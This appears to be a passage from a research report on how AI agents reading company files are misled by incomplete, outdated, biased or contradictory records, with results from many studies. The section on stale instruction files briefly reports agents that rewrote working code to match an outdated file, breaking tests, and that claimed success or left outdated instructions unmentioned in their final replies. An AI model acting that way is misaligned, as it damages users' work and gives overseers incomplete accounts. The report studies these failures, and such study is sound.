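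The hospital's doctors also had an opportunity to correct the algorithm, because they saw further information about many patients before deciding whom to enrol. The patients they enrolled were 19.2% Black. If they had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference. If they had picked the patients with the most predicted illness at each score, it would have been 26.9%.

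An agent can repeat this mistake without any training on cost data. If asked which customers most need help, it might count support tickets and overlook the customers who have given up on support. This could happen even if every ticket were accurate and the company had kept them all.

Measuring something can also change it. Berg and Bowker (1996), in *The Multiple Bodies of the Medical Record*, describe a Dutch cancer ward where nurses took temperatures every eight hours to fill in a chart, and doctors gave antibiotics when the chart showed a peak. They conclude that the record helps to produce the patient it describes. Even a weaker form of this effect can cause problems for a company. If the delivery company sends inspectors to the first depot on the agent's advice, the inspectors will write more reports about it, and next quarter's count will seem to confirm the ranking. The staff may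 also learn that reporting incidents brings inspectors, and report fewer.

### Whether biased text changes a model's answer

None of this research involved a language model reading the records. Several experiments have since found that slanted text changes what such models produce, though they tested different kinds of slant.

The most direct evidence concerns wording. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, invented notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia. Each note had a neutral version and others in which up to 21 words, phrases or sentences expressed doubt, blame or contempt. Vital signs and laboratory results were the same in every version. One patient "still has 10/10 pain" in the neutral version, but in another he was "insisting" that his pain was "still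 a 10", with the same sceptical quotation marks that the British doctors used. The models chose among four courses of action, scored 0 for the least responsive, 50 for either of two intermediate options and 100 for the most comprehensive.

All nine models leaned towards less intensive care when the notes were stigmatizing. A single stigmatizing sentence caused a significant shift, and the effect grew as more were added. Expressions of doubt lowered the treatment scores most. The effect was largest for fibromyalgia, possibly because no laboratory test confirms the illness, which leaves little evidence besides the patient's word. Huang and colleagues also varied the patients' names, ages, genders and, for three of the conditions, race, but these mattered far less than the wording.

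Some of the changes went beyond tone, so part of the shift may be a response to different information. In the sickle cell notes, a patient who "sometimes" needs more oxycodone than prescribed becomes one who "frequently overuses" it and swears at a nurse. The most comprehensive option is also not always the best medicine. But neither point easily explains an effect that appeared in every model and grew with the amount of altered wording.

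The models in the main test ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off or at its minimum. Huang and colleagues then turned up the reasoning of the most affected model for each condition, which reduced the bias but did not remove it. Asking the model to rewrite the note in neutral language before deciding worked less well.

In a real system, the search also influences which side of a matter the model reads. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, separated this effect from the others by using questions with correct answers on either side. Asked for a famous athlete, for instance, a model can truthfully name a woman or a man. They scored each answer 1 for a woman and −1 for a man and took the average, so that 0 meant balance. They did the same for the retrieved documents, and used a similar scale for conservative and liberal answers to political questions. Their equation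 for the whole system is:

*R* = *s* × *E* + *L* + *ε*

Here *R* is the bias of the final answers, *E* is the bias of the documents the search returns, *L* is the bias of the language model when it gets no documents, and *ε* is whatever remains. The sensitivity *s* is how strongly the model follows the documents. If *s* is 0.5, shifting the documents' bias by 0.4 shifts the answers' bias by 0.2.

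Kim and colleagues trained 120 versions of the search's embedding model to vary its bias, *E*, and tested 40 of them with six language models. The answers' bias rose linearly with the search's bias, more steeply for gender than for politics. Answers were usually still biased when the search was balanced, because most of the language models already favoured one side. Llama 405B gave an even mix of men and women only when the search favoured women by 0.32. The answers also changed linearly with the mix of documents in the corpus, unless the embedding model was extremely biased.

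A company could therefore balance its files and still get one-sided answers. Kim and colleagues retrieved only one document per question, though, and a typical system returns several. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) extends the approach by varying the bias at each position in the list of results. It approximates the output's bias as a sum of the biases at each position, weighted by how strongly the model responds to a document in that position. The order of the depots' reports could therefore matter as well as their number. If the search returned ten of the 24 reports in proportion, seven or eight would come from the first depot, but all ten might if that depot's reports matched the wording of the question better.

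An earlier study, *No Free Lunch* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2024), tested corpora with 0% to 100% unfair samples and found that 20%, the smallest share above zero, was enough to produce biased answers. This result is less relevant to records that are true but one-sided, because some of the unfair samples were false. For a task on reading scores, the researchers gave every girl a high score and every boy a low one. Their finding about clean corpora is more useful here. Even after they removed the unfair samples, retrieval could make answers less fair, because the retrieved text made the models more confident and less likely to answer that they did not know. The agent with 24 accurate reports may be overconfident for the same reason.

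Huang and colleagues used invented notes, and the experiments by Kim and Hu and their colleagues used public data. Obermeyer and colleagues used a real organization's records, but no language model. These studies show that slanted text can change a model's answer and that skewed records can distort real decisions. None of them measures how often an agent reading a company's own files gives worse advice because of what those files leave out, which is what a company would most want to know. Measuring that would take an independent count of what actually happened, and a company with large gaps in its records is unlikely to have one.

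### Telling the model that records are missing

Someone might reply that the company can simply tell the agent to allow for unreported incidents. A general warning will not fix the ranking. If the agent assumes that both depots failed to report the same share, it will raise both counts and still find the first three times as dangerous. It needs a separate reporting rate for each depot:

estimated incidents = reports ÷ reporting rate

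With the right rates, this gives 18 ÷ 0.9 = 20 for the first depot and 6 ÷ 0.3 = 20 for the second. The rates have to be fairly exact, especially the low one. If the company thinks the second depot reports 20% of its incidents, the estimate is 30, and if it thinks 40%, the estimate is 15. The same 10-point errors for the first depot give estimates of 22.5 and 18.

Even if an agent knows the correct reporting rate, chance can make its estimate wrong. If each of 20 incidents has a 30% chance of producing a report, there will be fewer than four reports or more than eight about 22% of the time. Dividing by the 30% rate would then give an estimate of no more than 10 incidents or at least 30. Using a single rate may also be misleading if staff report every broken bone and ignore near misses, because the agent would inflate the count of serious injuries, which the depot had already reported in full.

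The 24 reports do not contain these rates, so the company needs a second source that covers the same incidents for a different reason, such as a first-aid log. Suppose the second depot's log lists 10 of the quarter's incidents, and staff also reported 3 of those 10. That suggests staff reported 30% of the depot's incidents, so its 6 reports correspond to a total of 6 ÷ 0.3 = 20. If the first depot's log also lists 10 incidents and staff reported 9 of them, the same calculation gives 18 ÷ 0.9 = 20. Statisticians call this method capture-recapture because ecologists use it to estimate animal populations by catching animals twice.

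The method assumes that an incident in the log is no more likely than any other to have a report, but serious injuries probably end up in both. If 5 of the 10 logged incidents at the second depot had reports, the estimate would fall to 12, and the depot would again look safer than it is. An agent could do the calculation itself only if it had access to the log and knew to look for it.

Instructions for the other two mechanisms are not much easier to write. Huang and colleagues asked models to rewrite stigmatizing notes and gave them definitions of doubt, blame and contempt. The models removed only part of the effect, even though the offending words were in the text. With a stand-in measure, the agent needs some direct evidence of the quantity the company cares about. Obermeyer and colleagues had such evidence in their patients' diagnoses and laboratory results.

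Without any of this, the agent can at least tell the manager that the first depot filed three times as many reports, but that the reports alone don't show which depot is more dangerous. The manager would then have a reason to ask why the second depot files so few.

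## Documents that no longer apply

Outdated records can mislead an agent, just as incomplete ones did at the depots. The purchasing firm's wiki page misleads the agent because the page still lists a $50,000 limit, which finance has since lowered to $25,000.

### Stale is not the same as old

Whether a document is out of date depends on the question as well as the document. Suppose finance lowered the limit on 1 March 2025. The old page is out of date for a manager who wants to place a $40,000 order today. But an auditor checking whether a $40,000 order in February 2025 broke the rules needs the old page, because the new rule would give the wrong answer. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) gives the real example of medical negligence, where the relevant medical knowledge is what was valid when the doctor acted. A system that used only the newest sources would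 judge the doctor by knowledge that nobody had yet.

To answer both questions, a system needs the page's validity interval, the period during which its content applies. Most software records only a file's creation and last-edit dates, and neither shows when a rule ended. One date per file is also not enough, because each fact in a document can have its own interval, as *NuggetIndex* (2026) points out. For example, the purchasing page might list five rules, only one of which finance changed.

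Many old documents still apply. Public Health Wales' *Policies and procedures management* (2025), an internal audit of a Welsh health agency, found policies in force that the central database listed as overdue for review. Managers said they might not be able to remove the review dates, because the software's date fields are mandatory. Two documents in the auditors' sample were labeled "archived", although notes in the database suggested that staff might still be using them. An agent that skipped everything overdue or archived could have missed rules that applied. These problems appeared in a well-run register, which the auditors gave their highest rating.

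An old rule can also still apply to some people but not others. *TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a university where students who enrolled before 2021 follow the old graduation rules. Whether the page with those rules is out of date therefore depends on when the student enrolled.

Edit dates can make a withdrawn rule look newer than its replacement. Suppose that in January 2026 someone repairs a broken table on the old purchasing page. The page now has a later edit date than the email that replaced its rule, so a system that picks the most recently edited document will use the withdrawn rule. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* that most updates on the web are minor changes, such as a corrected typo, but still reset the "last updated" date.

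Even a complete history of what people wrote may not show which rule applies now. Suppose an agent finds a limit of $50,000, then $25,000, then $50,000 again. Perhaps someone sent round an old handout and the limit is still $25,000, or perhaps finance changed it back to $50,000. *When Old Facts Return* (Yadav, 2026) gives a short proof of this problem. A system that sees only the values and their order receives the same input in both cases, so if it always gives the same answer to the same input, it must be wrong in one of them. A more capable model has the same problem, because the input doesn't show whether anyone with authority changed the rule.

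### Right answers that an outdated document overturns

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested how often an outdated document makes a model get a question wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly. They collected 317 "knowledge reversals", questions whose correct answer had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. A well-known legal reversal came in 2024, when the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a decision that had required judges to defer to federal agencies for four decades. For each question, the researchers wrote one short document supporting the current answer and one supporting the old answer. They based both on dated official sources that nobody had tampered with.

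Their first measure is the share of otherwise correct answers that the outdated document overturns:

*P* = (1 / |*E*|) × Σ 1[*aᵢ* ≠ *yᵢ*]

*E* is the set of questions that the model answers correctly without any document, and |*E*| is the number of questions in it. For each question *i* in *E*, *aᵢ* is the model's answer after it reads the outdated document, and *yᵢ* is the current answer. The bracket equals 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. If a model answers 50 questions correctly without a document and gets 15 of those wrong after reading the outdated one, *P* is 0.30. *P* excludes questions that the model gets wrong without a document, so it measures only the harm that the document does.

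In the neutral version of the test, the prompt presented the old recommendation as dated "retrieved documentation", with no instruction about whether to trust it. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then gave wrong answers to 30% and 37% of the medical questions they had previously answered correctly. When the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their existing knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. For each model, this instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none. A company that tells its agent to rely on company files rather than general knowledge is giving it much the same instruction.

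With that instruction, the rates for four open models ranged from 66% to 91% in medicine but from 17% to 35% in software. Larger models did not do consistently better. Llama-3.1-70B lost 91% of its correct medical answers, more than the smaller Llama model did.

Without documents, GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly in every domain, but an outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers (89%). Ahmed and colleagues do not name the prompt behind the 89%, but they report it among results obtained with the instruction to follow the document, so it is safer to compare it with the 66% and 75% than with the 30% and 37%. GPT-5.5 lost far fewer correct answers in the other domains: 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy.

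The same tendency to follow documents is useful when the documents are current. Six open models read the up-to-date medical documents under the same instruction, and each gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 questions. None of their previously correct answers became wrong.

The measure covers only questions that the model can answer from its training, which did not include the purchasing firm's approval limit. The agent has no correct answer to compare with the page's figure, so it is probably more likely to adopt that figure than the results suggest. The results probably overstate another risk, because the models in the experiment saw one document and could not look for more, whereas an agent can search again.

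### The same document on two dates

In a second experiment, Ahmed and colleagues kept the document fixed and changed only the date of the question. They chose 50 reversals for which official sources showed when the old recommendation had stopped applying. Each model saw the same document, question and pair of possible answers twice, once with a date on which the old recommendation still applied and once with a later date. The measure is the applicability gap:

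*G* = *R*(valid) − *R*(stale)

*R* is the share of questions to which the model gives the old answer. A model that always gives the old answer while that answer is correct, and never afterwards, has a gap of 1. The gap is 0 if the model always follows the document or always ignores it, regardless of the date.

The test used three prompt formats. One included only the dates of the document and the question. The other two also stated when the document stopped applying, one in a sentence and the other in a small table.

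| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Dates alone had little effect because they don't show whether a rule has changed. A policy written in 2015 might last one year or thirty. To use the date of the question, the model would need to have learned in training when the rule changed. Once the prompt states the end date, the model only has to check whether the question's date is later.

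Experiments on the internal states of the two large models support this explanation. For up to 20 reversals per model, the researchers copied the model's internal state at the question's date from the prompt with the earlier date into the prompt with the later one. This shifted the model's preference between the two answers by almost exactly as much as changing the date did (23.08 against 23.07 for Qwen and 7.82 against 7.78 for Llama, in raw model scores). Copying the state around the document's date had almost no effect. Some of the components responsible also helped the models compare ordinary dates and numbers, so the models seem to have no special mechanism for judging whether a document is stale.

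Ahmed and colleagues conclude that capable models can apply an explicit rule about validity but do not reliably infer one from dates. That is a fair description, though models given only dates scored low partly because they lacked information. A person who saw only a 2015 policy and today's date couldn't tell whether the policy still applied either. The perfect scores also depend on the format, since a model with two options can reject the old one and choose the other. But an agent that learns that the $50,000 limit ended on 1 March still has to find the new limit.

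Mentioning the old value at all may make small models less accurate. Yadav tested a model with 7 billion parameters, about the size of the two small ones in the table, on 130 questions about values that had changed in software projects. It answered 95.4% correctly when it saw only the current value, and 84.6% when the text also gave the old one, in the form "was A; is now B".

### Outdated text beside current text

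An agent often retrieves the old and new versions of a document together. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, measured the effect of this. Their software compared monthly copies of Wikipedia, beginning with those of June and July 2024, and picked out sentences in which a fact had changed. A language model then wrote a question about each change, with a current answer and an outdated one. The researchers used 10,000 of the resulting 96,124 questions to test three models from 2024: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B.

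An answer scored 1 if it was correct, 0 if the model expressed uncertainty and −1 if it was wrong or misleading. A model that always answers and is right half the time therefore scores 0. The prompt included the current date, each passage's last-modified date and an instruction to prefer the most current information.

Ouyang and colleagues report that outdated text cut performance by at least 20%, even when the current text was also present. The effect is clearest in sets of three passages. When the set had one passage with the current answer and two that were merely on the same topic, Llama-3.1-70B scored 88.7 out of 100. When an outdated passage replaced one of those two, the model's score fell to 67.0. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 84.5 to 48.2, and Qwen2.5-7B from 73.1 to 34.6.

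The order of the passages also affected the scores, even though their dates were visible. When the prompt contained only the current and the outdated passage, Llama-3.1-70B scored 83.9 with the newer one first and 61.0 with it last. Qwen2.5-7B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 7.8 with the newer passage first and 61.5 with it last.

The test was harder than some real cases because the outdated passages came from earlier versions of the same article and closely resembled the current ones. Old and new versions of a company policy resemble each other in the same way, but an outdated training handout may look very different from the policy that replaced it.

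### Ranking by date

An obvious remedy is to rank newer documents higher. Ahmed and colleagues tested a rule that takes the four best matches for a question and reorders them by this score:

*s* = 0.5 × cos + 0.5 × *r* + 0.1 × *I*

The first term is the cosine similarity between the question and the document. In the second, *r* is the document's year, rescaled from 0 for the oldest document in the index to 1 for the newest. *I* is 1 if the document contains explicit wording about one rule replacing another, and 0 otherwise.

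Suppose the purchasing firm's index held only the old page, from 2023, and finance's email, from 2025, and that their similarities to the manager's question were 0.85 and 0.75. The email states that it replaces the old limit. The page would score 0.5 × 0.85 + 0 = 0.425, and the email 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.975. If someone then repaired the table in 2026, the page would count as the newest document and score 0.925, while the email would fall to 0.475. The 0.1 the email gets for stating that it replaces the old limit is far too little to make up for the page's wrong date.

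The researchers tested the rule with one current and two outdated documents per question, using Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine. With accurate dates, the rule reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, though the smallest reduction, for Qwen in medicine, could easily be chance. After reranking, outdated documents still overturned 53% to 61% of the correct answers. Without dates, three of the four results improved by 1 to 4 points and one got slightly worse, but all of these changes could be chance. With wrong dates, the rule never selected the current document in any domain, so it did worse than ordinary search.

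Ranking by recency also hides old documents that are still right. In Ouyang and colleagues' search engine, a penalty for age lowered the share of questions with outdated text in the top five results from 88% to 50%, but it also lowered the share with the current answer there from 87% to 70%. Yadav found that sorting retrieved statements by when the system received them reduced accuracy from 61.5% to 50.8%, apparently because new statements about other matters crowded out the relevant one. When the old statements arrived again after the new ones, accuracy with sorting was only 6.9%.

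Dates can also mislead a language model that does the ranking itself, because a recent date doesn't show whether a passage still applies. Fang and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, rank passages by relevance, then added invented publication dates and had them rank again. All seven moved passages with recent dates up the list. The top ten results became between 0.8 and 4.8 years newer on average, and one passage moved 95 places. The larger models were generally less affected. These results are compatible with the small gaps Ahmed and colleagues found for dates alone.

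A better method is to rank by validity interval. Nam and colleagues measure how far the time that a question concerns, *t*, lies outside the interval from *s* to *e* during which a clause applies:

Δ = 0 if *s* ≤ *t* ≤ *e*; otherwise Δ = the smaller of |*t* − *s*| and |*t* − *e*|

The old purchasing page has a distance of 0 for the auditor's question about February 2025 and about two months for an order placed in May 2025. The full method combines this distance with other dates and the similarity of the texts.

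They tested it on 12,000 invented questions in Korean about laws, university rules, company policies and terms of service. It raised keyword search's score from 0.209 to 0.282, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how near the top of the results the right documents appear. A filter that used the correct dates, which no real system would have, scored 0.332.

One weakness is that Δ grows gradually. The day after finance lowered the limit, the old page would be only one day out of date and would lose almost nothing in the ranking, even though its rule no longer applied. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) makes the general objection that recency is a "soft ranking adjustment", whereas supersession, the replacement of one record by a later one with authority on the same matter, is a "hard validity constraint".

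A hard constraint needs dependable dates, however. When Nam and colleagues removed every document whose effective dates did not fit the question, keyword search's score fell to 0.168, lower than with no filter. They don't explain why, but such a filter can discard the right document if it misreads a date. Strict filtering worked much better for statutes in *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), where accuracy dropped substantially without the filter. The dates on which a statute applied are usually on public record, whereas a wiki page rarely has an end date. A company could instead keep old versions out of the index, but then the agent could not answer the auditor.

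### How common stale documents are

The best counts of outdated documentation come from software projects, because a program can check whether the files and functions that a document mentions still exist. *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (2022) found at least one outdated reference in 28.9% of 918 leading projects on GitHub and in 5.4% of 1,879 Google projects. Those references had been wrong for more than four years on average. The share of individual references that were outdated was smaller, at 3.9% in the GitHub projects and 2.7% in the Google projects.

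Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, applied the same kind of check to instruction files, in which developers describe a project for AI coding agents. They found apparently stale references in 23.0% of 356 public projects. One of them inspected 50 flagged references by hand and found only 32 clearly stale. The check also misses references added after the file's first version, so the true share could be higher or lower. They treat the figure as a sign that the check works rather than as a precise estimate.

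*Codified Context* (2026), a developer's account of building a large program with AI agents, reports at least two occasions when outdated specifications led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes.

Ordinary policies are much harder to check. *Veterans Health Care* (2017), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how the health service for American veterans was reviewing about 800 national policy documents to withdraw or renew the outdated ones. The service did not plan to review its memos and standard operating procedures, because it had no central store of them and finding them all would have taken too much work. Yet its offices were still issuing policy by memo. An organization that doesn't know what documents it has can't count the outdated ones.

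None of these figures gives the share of a typical company's wiki pages or policies that are stale. The checks on software would miss the purchasing page, because "$50,000" doesn't refer to anything that has disappeared. The earlier assumption that 10% of questions touch a stale document is therefore still a guess.

### Whether stronger models will solve this

Most of these experiments used models that are now old. The large models succeeded with explicit end dates, which suggests that stronger models might handle stale documents better. The newest evidence, from coding agents, only partly supports this.

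For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small software projects whose instruction files specified one convention while all the existing code used another. They had two coding agents, Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (running GPT-6 Sol), add a feature to each project. The agents followed the stale file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still followed the file in 86.2% of its choices in those runs. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

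The share of choices that followed existing code rose from 4.2% to 91.4% after one added sentence gave the code priority when it disagreed with the documentation. The models could evidently follow the current convention once they knew which source had priority. Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to training that ranks instructions, including instruction files, above anything a model reads through a tool, such as code.

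Agents usually retrieve wiki pages through a tool as well, so the 90.1% does not apply to them. The added sentence also worked because the code was always the current source in these projects. If a team had just written a new standard and not yet updated its code, an agent would be right to follow the file, and the sentence would mislead it.

Agents do better when a stale instruction visibly fails. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) tested three real, outdated instructions by having Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fix bugs in the projects concerned. One gave a command for running tests in a folder that no longer existed. The agents used the old folder in 78 of 80 runs but fixed the bug in 79. The second, about where to add new code, misled them in 55 of 80 runs. The third named a file that none of the tasks required, and no agent looked for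 it. Agents used an outdated path in 133 runs and found the right place in 130 of them, typically within two further steps.

The success rate overstates how fully the agents recovered. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale test command, its first check of the repaired code ran no tests, yet the software reported success. Agents mentioned the outdated instruction in their final reply in only 21 of the 133 runs. None corrected the file, though nobody had asked them to, so the next agent would encounter the same error.

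The missing folder gave the coding agents a reason to look elsewhere. The purchasing agent has no such reason, because applying a withdrawn rule to a $40,000 order causes no error. A more capable agent may be more likely to search for a later message from finance before it answers. That would help at the purchasing firm, where finance sent an email, but not at a firm where finance announced the new limit only in a meeting.

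## Documents that contradict each other

If the purchasing agent does look for a later message, it may find finance's email and then have two limits for the same order, $50,000 from the wiki page and $25,000 from the email. This conflict is easy to settle because finance sets the limit and sent the email to replace the old limit. Other apparent contradictions need different treatment, and an agent that always picks the newest or most official document will get some of them wrong.

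### What settles a contradiction

Apparent contradictions differ in what it takes to resolve them:

| Kind | Example at the purchasing firm | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Supersession | The wiki page gives a limit of $50,000, and finance's later email gives $25,000 | Finding out which record has authority now |
| Difference of scope | One contract with a supplier allows 30 days for payment, and another allows 60 | Finding out which contract the invoice belongs to |
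| Error | Finance's signed memo gives the new limit as $52,000, and its email gives $25,000 | Asking finance |
| Disagreement | One laboratory wants to keep a supplier because its equipment rarely fails, and another wants to drop it because repairs take weeks | A decision by someone with the authority to make it |

The wording of two chunks often doesn't show which kind of contradiction they form. If one gives a limit of $50,000 and the other gives $25,000, they could come from an old and a new policy, from the policies of two offices, or from a correct memo and a mistyped one. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a web search for "When did Toyota first come?" in which the short excerpts returned gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other dates. The full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events, such as the founding of a division or the release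 of a first car, so there was no contradiction.

Cattan and colleagues asked trained annotators to sort the search results for 458 questions into similar categories. The sources gave differing answers to 297 of the questions. In 115 of these cases the answers were compatible, in another 115 they reflected a real disagreement, and in 62 they differed because some were outdated. Only five cases involved a false statement. The researchers picked questions that were likely to produce conflicts, and search engines rank unreliable pages lower, so the mix of conflicts in a company's files may be very different. The best of the five models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the right category for only 65.3% of the questions.

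A document can also conflict with what the model learned in training, as in Ahmed and colleagues' tests with outdated documents. This conflict needs a different remedy from one between two documents, which an agent can compare by author, date and scope, because what the model learned in training isn't labeled with that information. One way to detect such a conflict is to ask the model the same question with and without the documents and compare the answers.

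### How often models report a conflict

Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseRAG*, tested whether models tell the user about conflicting documents. (Their benchmark is unrelated to EnterpriseRAG-Bench.) They built 983 test cases from 491 real questions in the logs of systems that Chinese organizations use for energy, medical, legal, financial and other work. In 309 cases, the documents contained a factual conflict. Only 27 of these occurred naturally. A language model created the other 282 by rewriting a passage so that a number, date, name or conclusion contradicted the original.

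All 13 models reported fewer than half of the conflicts. DeepSeek-R1 reported the most, 44.3%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 42.3%. Claude Opus 4.5 reported 26.9% and GPT-4.1 18.5%. Models that reason step by step before answering tended to do better, and DeepSeek-R1 was about 14 points ahead of DeepSeek-V3.1, which does not reason this way. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

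The scoring counted an answer only if it explicitly pointed out the contradiction and described it. Miao and colleagues illustrate the rule with a memo that sets a meeting for 28 October and a later notice that moves it to 29 October. A model that answered "28 October" rightly failed, but one that answered "29 October" without mentioning the memo would also fail, even though most employees would want that answer. The rule suits the rewritten passages better, since a model often cannot tell which version is the original.

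Some cases included written instructions for handling conflicts, such as presenting both versions and citing their sources. All 13 models reported more conflicts in the 113 cases with such instructions than in the 193 without. The instructions were not assigned at random, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Legal questions, for example, came with the most rules about handling evidence. It is still plausible that the instructions increased reporting, because a model without them may treat its task as giving one clear answer.

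Other evidence also suggests that models notice more conflicts than they mention. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) explicitly tested whether models recognized that documents disagreed, and they did about 90% of the time. Those documents took opposite sides of yes-or-no questions, so the conflicts were probably easier to spot than a changed date in a long file.

A system can report a conflict between documents and still answer incorrectly. In EnterpriseRAG-Bench, Sun and colleagues included 20 questions about pairs of documents in which one replaces facts in the other, and required the up-to-date answer. The system with keyword search got 18 right, the agent that explored the files got 16, and vector search got 12. Keyword search also found the largest share of the documents needed (82.5%, against 72.5% for the agent and 55.0% for vector search), so some of the wrong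 answers may have occurred only because the system didn't find a document.

Twenty questions are too few to rank the systems. Keyword search got 18 right, which is consistent with a true accuracy on such questions of anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The range is about 58% to 92% for the agent and 39% to 78% for vector search. The agent could easily be better than keyword search, and even keyword search's lead over vector search could be luck.

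### What tips a model towards one document

An agent that doesn't report the conflict has to answer from one of the documents, and its choice depends partly on things that have little to do with which one is right. In an early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan and colleagues gave models real web pages that supported opposite answers to contentious questions. How closely a page matched the question mattered much more than its style. Models sided with a page substantially more often after the researchers added a line at the top stating that the text was about the question, while adding scientific references had no effect or a slightly negative one. At the purchasing firm, an agent could therefore follow a page titled "Do I need finance's approval?" over an email with the subject line "Housekeeping", even if the email is right.

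The order of the documents can also matter, though the findings conflict. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) estimated how much each piece of evidence contributed to an answer. For ambiguous questions with four pieces of evidence, the first accounted for 59.0% of the total in Llama-3.1-8B and 55.2% in GPT-OSS-20B, even after the researchers shuffled the order. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which used other models and another way of estimating influence, found that models relied more on the first documents when these were the best matches, but relied equally on all of them when the order was random. Ouyang and colleagues had already found that putting the newer passage first helped one model and hurt another, so no single order is safe for all models.

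The order of documents also affects how certain a model is. In *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026), a study of biomedical questions, adding an incorrect document to a correct one made models less certain, and the drop was more than 50% larger when the incorrect document came first. But adding a correct document before an incorrect one made four models more certain, even though their evidence now conflicted. A company therefore can't rely on a model's confidence to reveal a conflict.

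Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied apparent authority with 13 open models and 7,440 pairs of invented facts. The two tables in each pair described the same fictional person, building or other subject and differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The model had to choose between the two values, *A* and *B*. The researchers then named a source for each table and measured the change in the probability that the model gave to *A*:

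shift = *P*(*A* with sources) − *P*(*A* without sources)

Subtracting the probability measured without sources removes any leaning the model already had. All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked as having no source. Eleven favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

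Inside a company, an AI agent that favors official documents over informal messages would usually make better recommendations, because a policy page is a better guide than a colleague's chat message. But it could follow an outdated policy if the head of finance had announced a change in chat and the page had not been updated.

### Copies that look like confirmation

In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, repeating a value influenced models more than the authority of its source did. When two different social media users gave one value and a government agency gave another, every model favored the users' value, and the average probability shifted toward it by 33.9 percentage points. Showing one user's table twice, under the same name, shifted it by 30.0 points. Naming both users above a single table shifted it by only 6.2 points, and the models still favored the agency's value. The models were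 therefore responding mostly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of sources.

Companies often repeat text across documents. Suppose finance set the $50,000 limit in a memo, and staff copied the memo into the wiki, a training handout and the sales team's notes. Finance later lowered the limit in a second memo. An agent that finds the three copies and the second memo has to judge which limit applies.

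A likelihood ratio expresses how strongly a piece of evidence favours one claim over another. It is the probability of finding the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the rival claim is true. Say that each copy favours $50,000 with a ratio of 3, the amending memo favours $25,000 with a ratio of 5, and the two limits were equally likely beforehand. If the copies were independent, their ratios would multiply:

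odds of $50,000 against $25,000 = (3 × 3 × 3) : 5 = 27 : 5

The old limit would then have a probability of 27/32, or 84%. But whoever pasted the memo into the handout did not check the figure with finance and would have pasted it whether or not it still applied. Given the first copy, the others are equally probable under either claim, so each has a ratio of 1:

odds of $50,000 against $25,000 = (3 × 1 × 1) : 5 = 3 : 5

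The new limit is now more likely, with a probability of 62.5%. A small mistake about how independent the copies are could reverse this result. If the agent gave the second and third copies a ratio of just 1.3 each, the old limit would again be slightly more likely, by 5.07 to 5.

Even a ratio of 3 for the first copy may be too high. The old memo would exist whether or not finance later changed the limit, so it is weak evidence about whether the limit changed. Once the agent knows that the amending memo replaces the old one, it has no reason to count documents.

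Schuster and colleagues instructed models to assess each source's credibility and not to be swayed by "simple repetition". This helped, but most models still departed from their original preferences. Additional training worked better for one small model, Gemma-3-4B. Combined with a prompt about credibility, it cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, though the researchers don't know whether this would carry over to realistic documents. Their test required models to choose immediately between two answers, without reasoning, which probably made repetition sway them more than it would sway an agent that compares its sources first.

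A company could instead remove duplicates before the model reads them. The result with two names above one table suggests showing the shared text once and listing the places where it appears. Software can easily find exact copies, but it may miss a handout that paraphrases the memo. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, additional paraphrases influenced Llama-3.1-70B less than additional distinct documents did, but some smaller models gave paraphrases more weight. Removing duplicates could also discard real corroboration. If the legal department checked the limit with finance before writing it down, its note is separate evidence and shouldn't be merged with the copies. To tell corroboration from copies, the agent needs the archival provenance of each document, including where its author got the figure.

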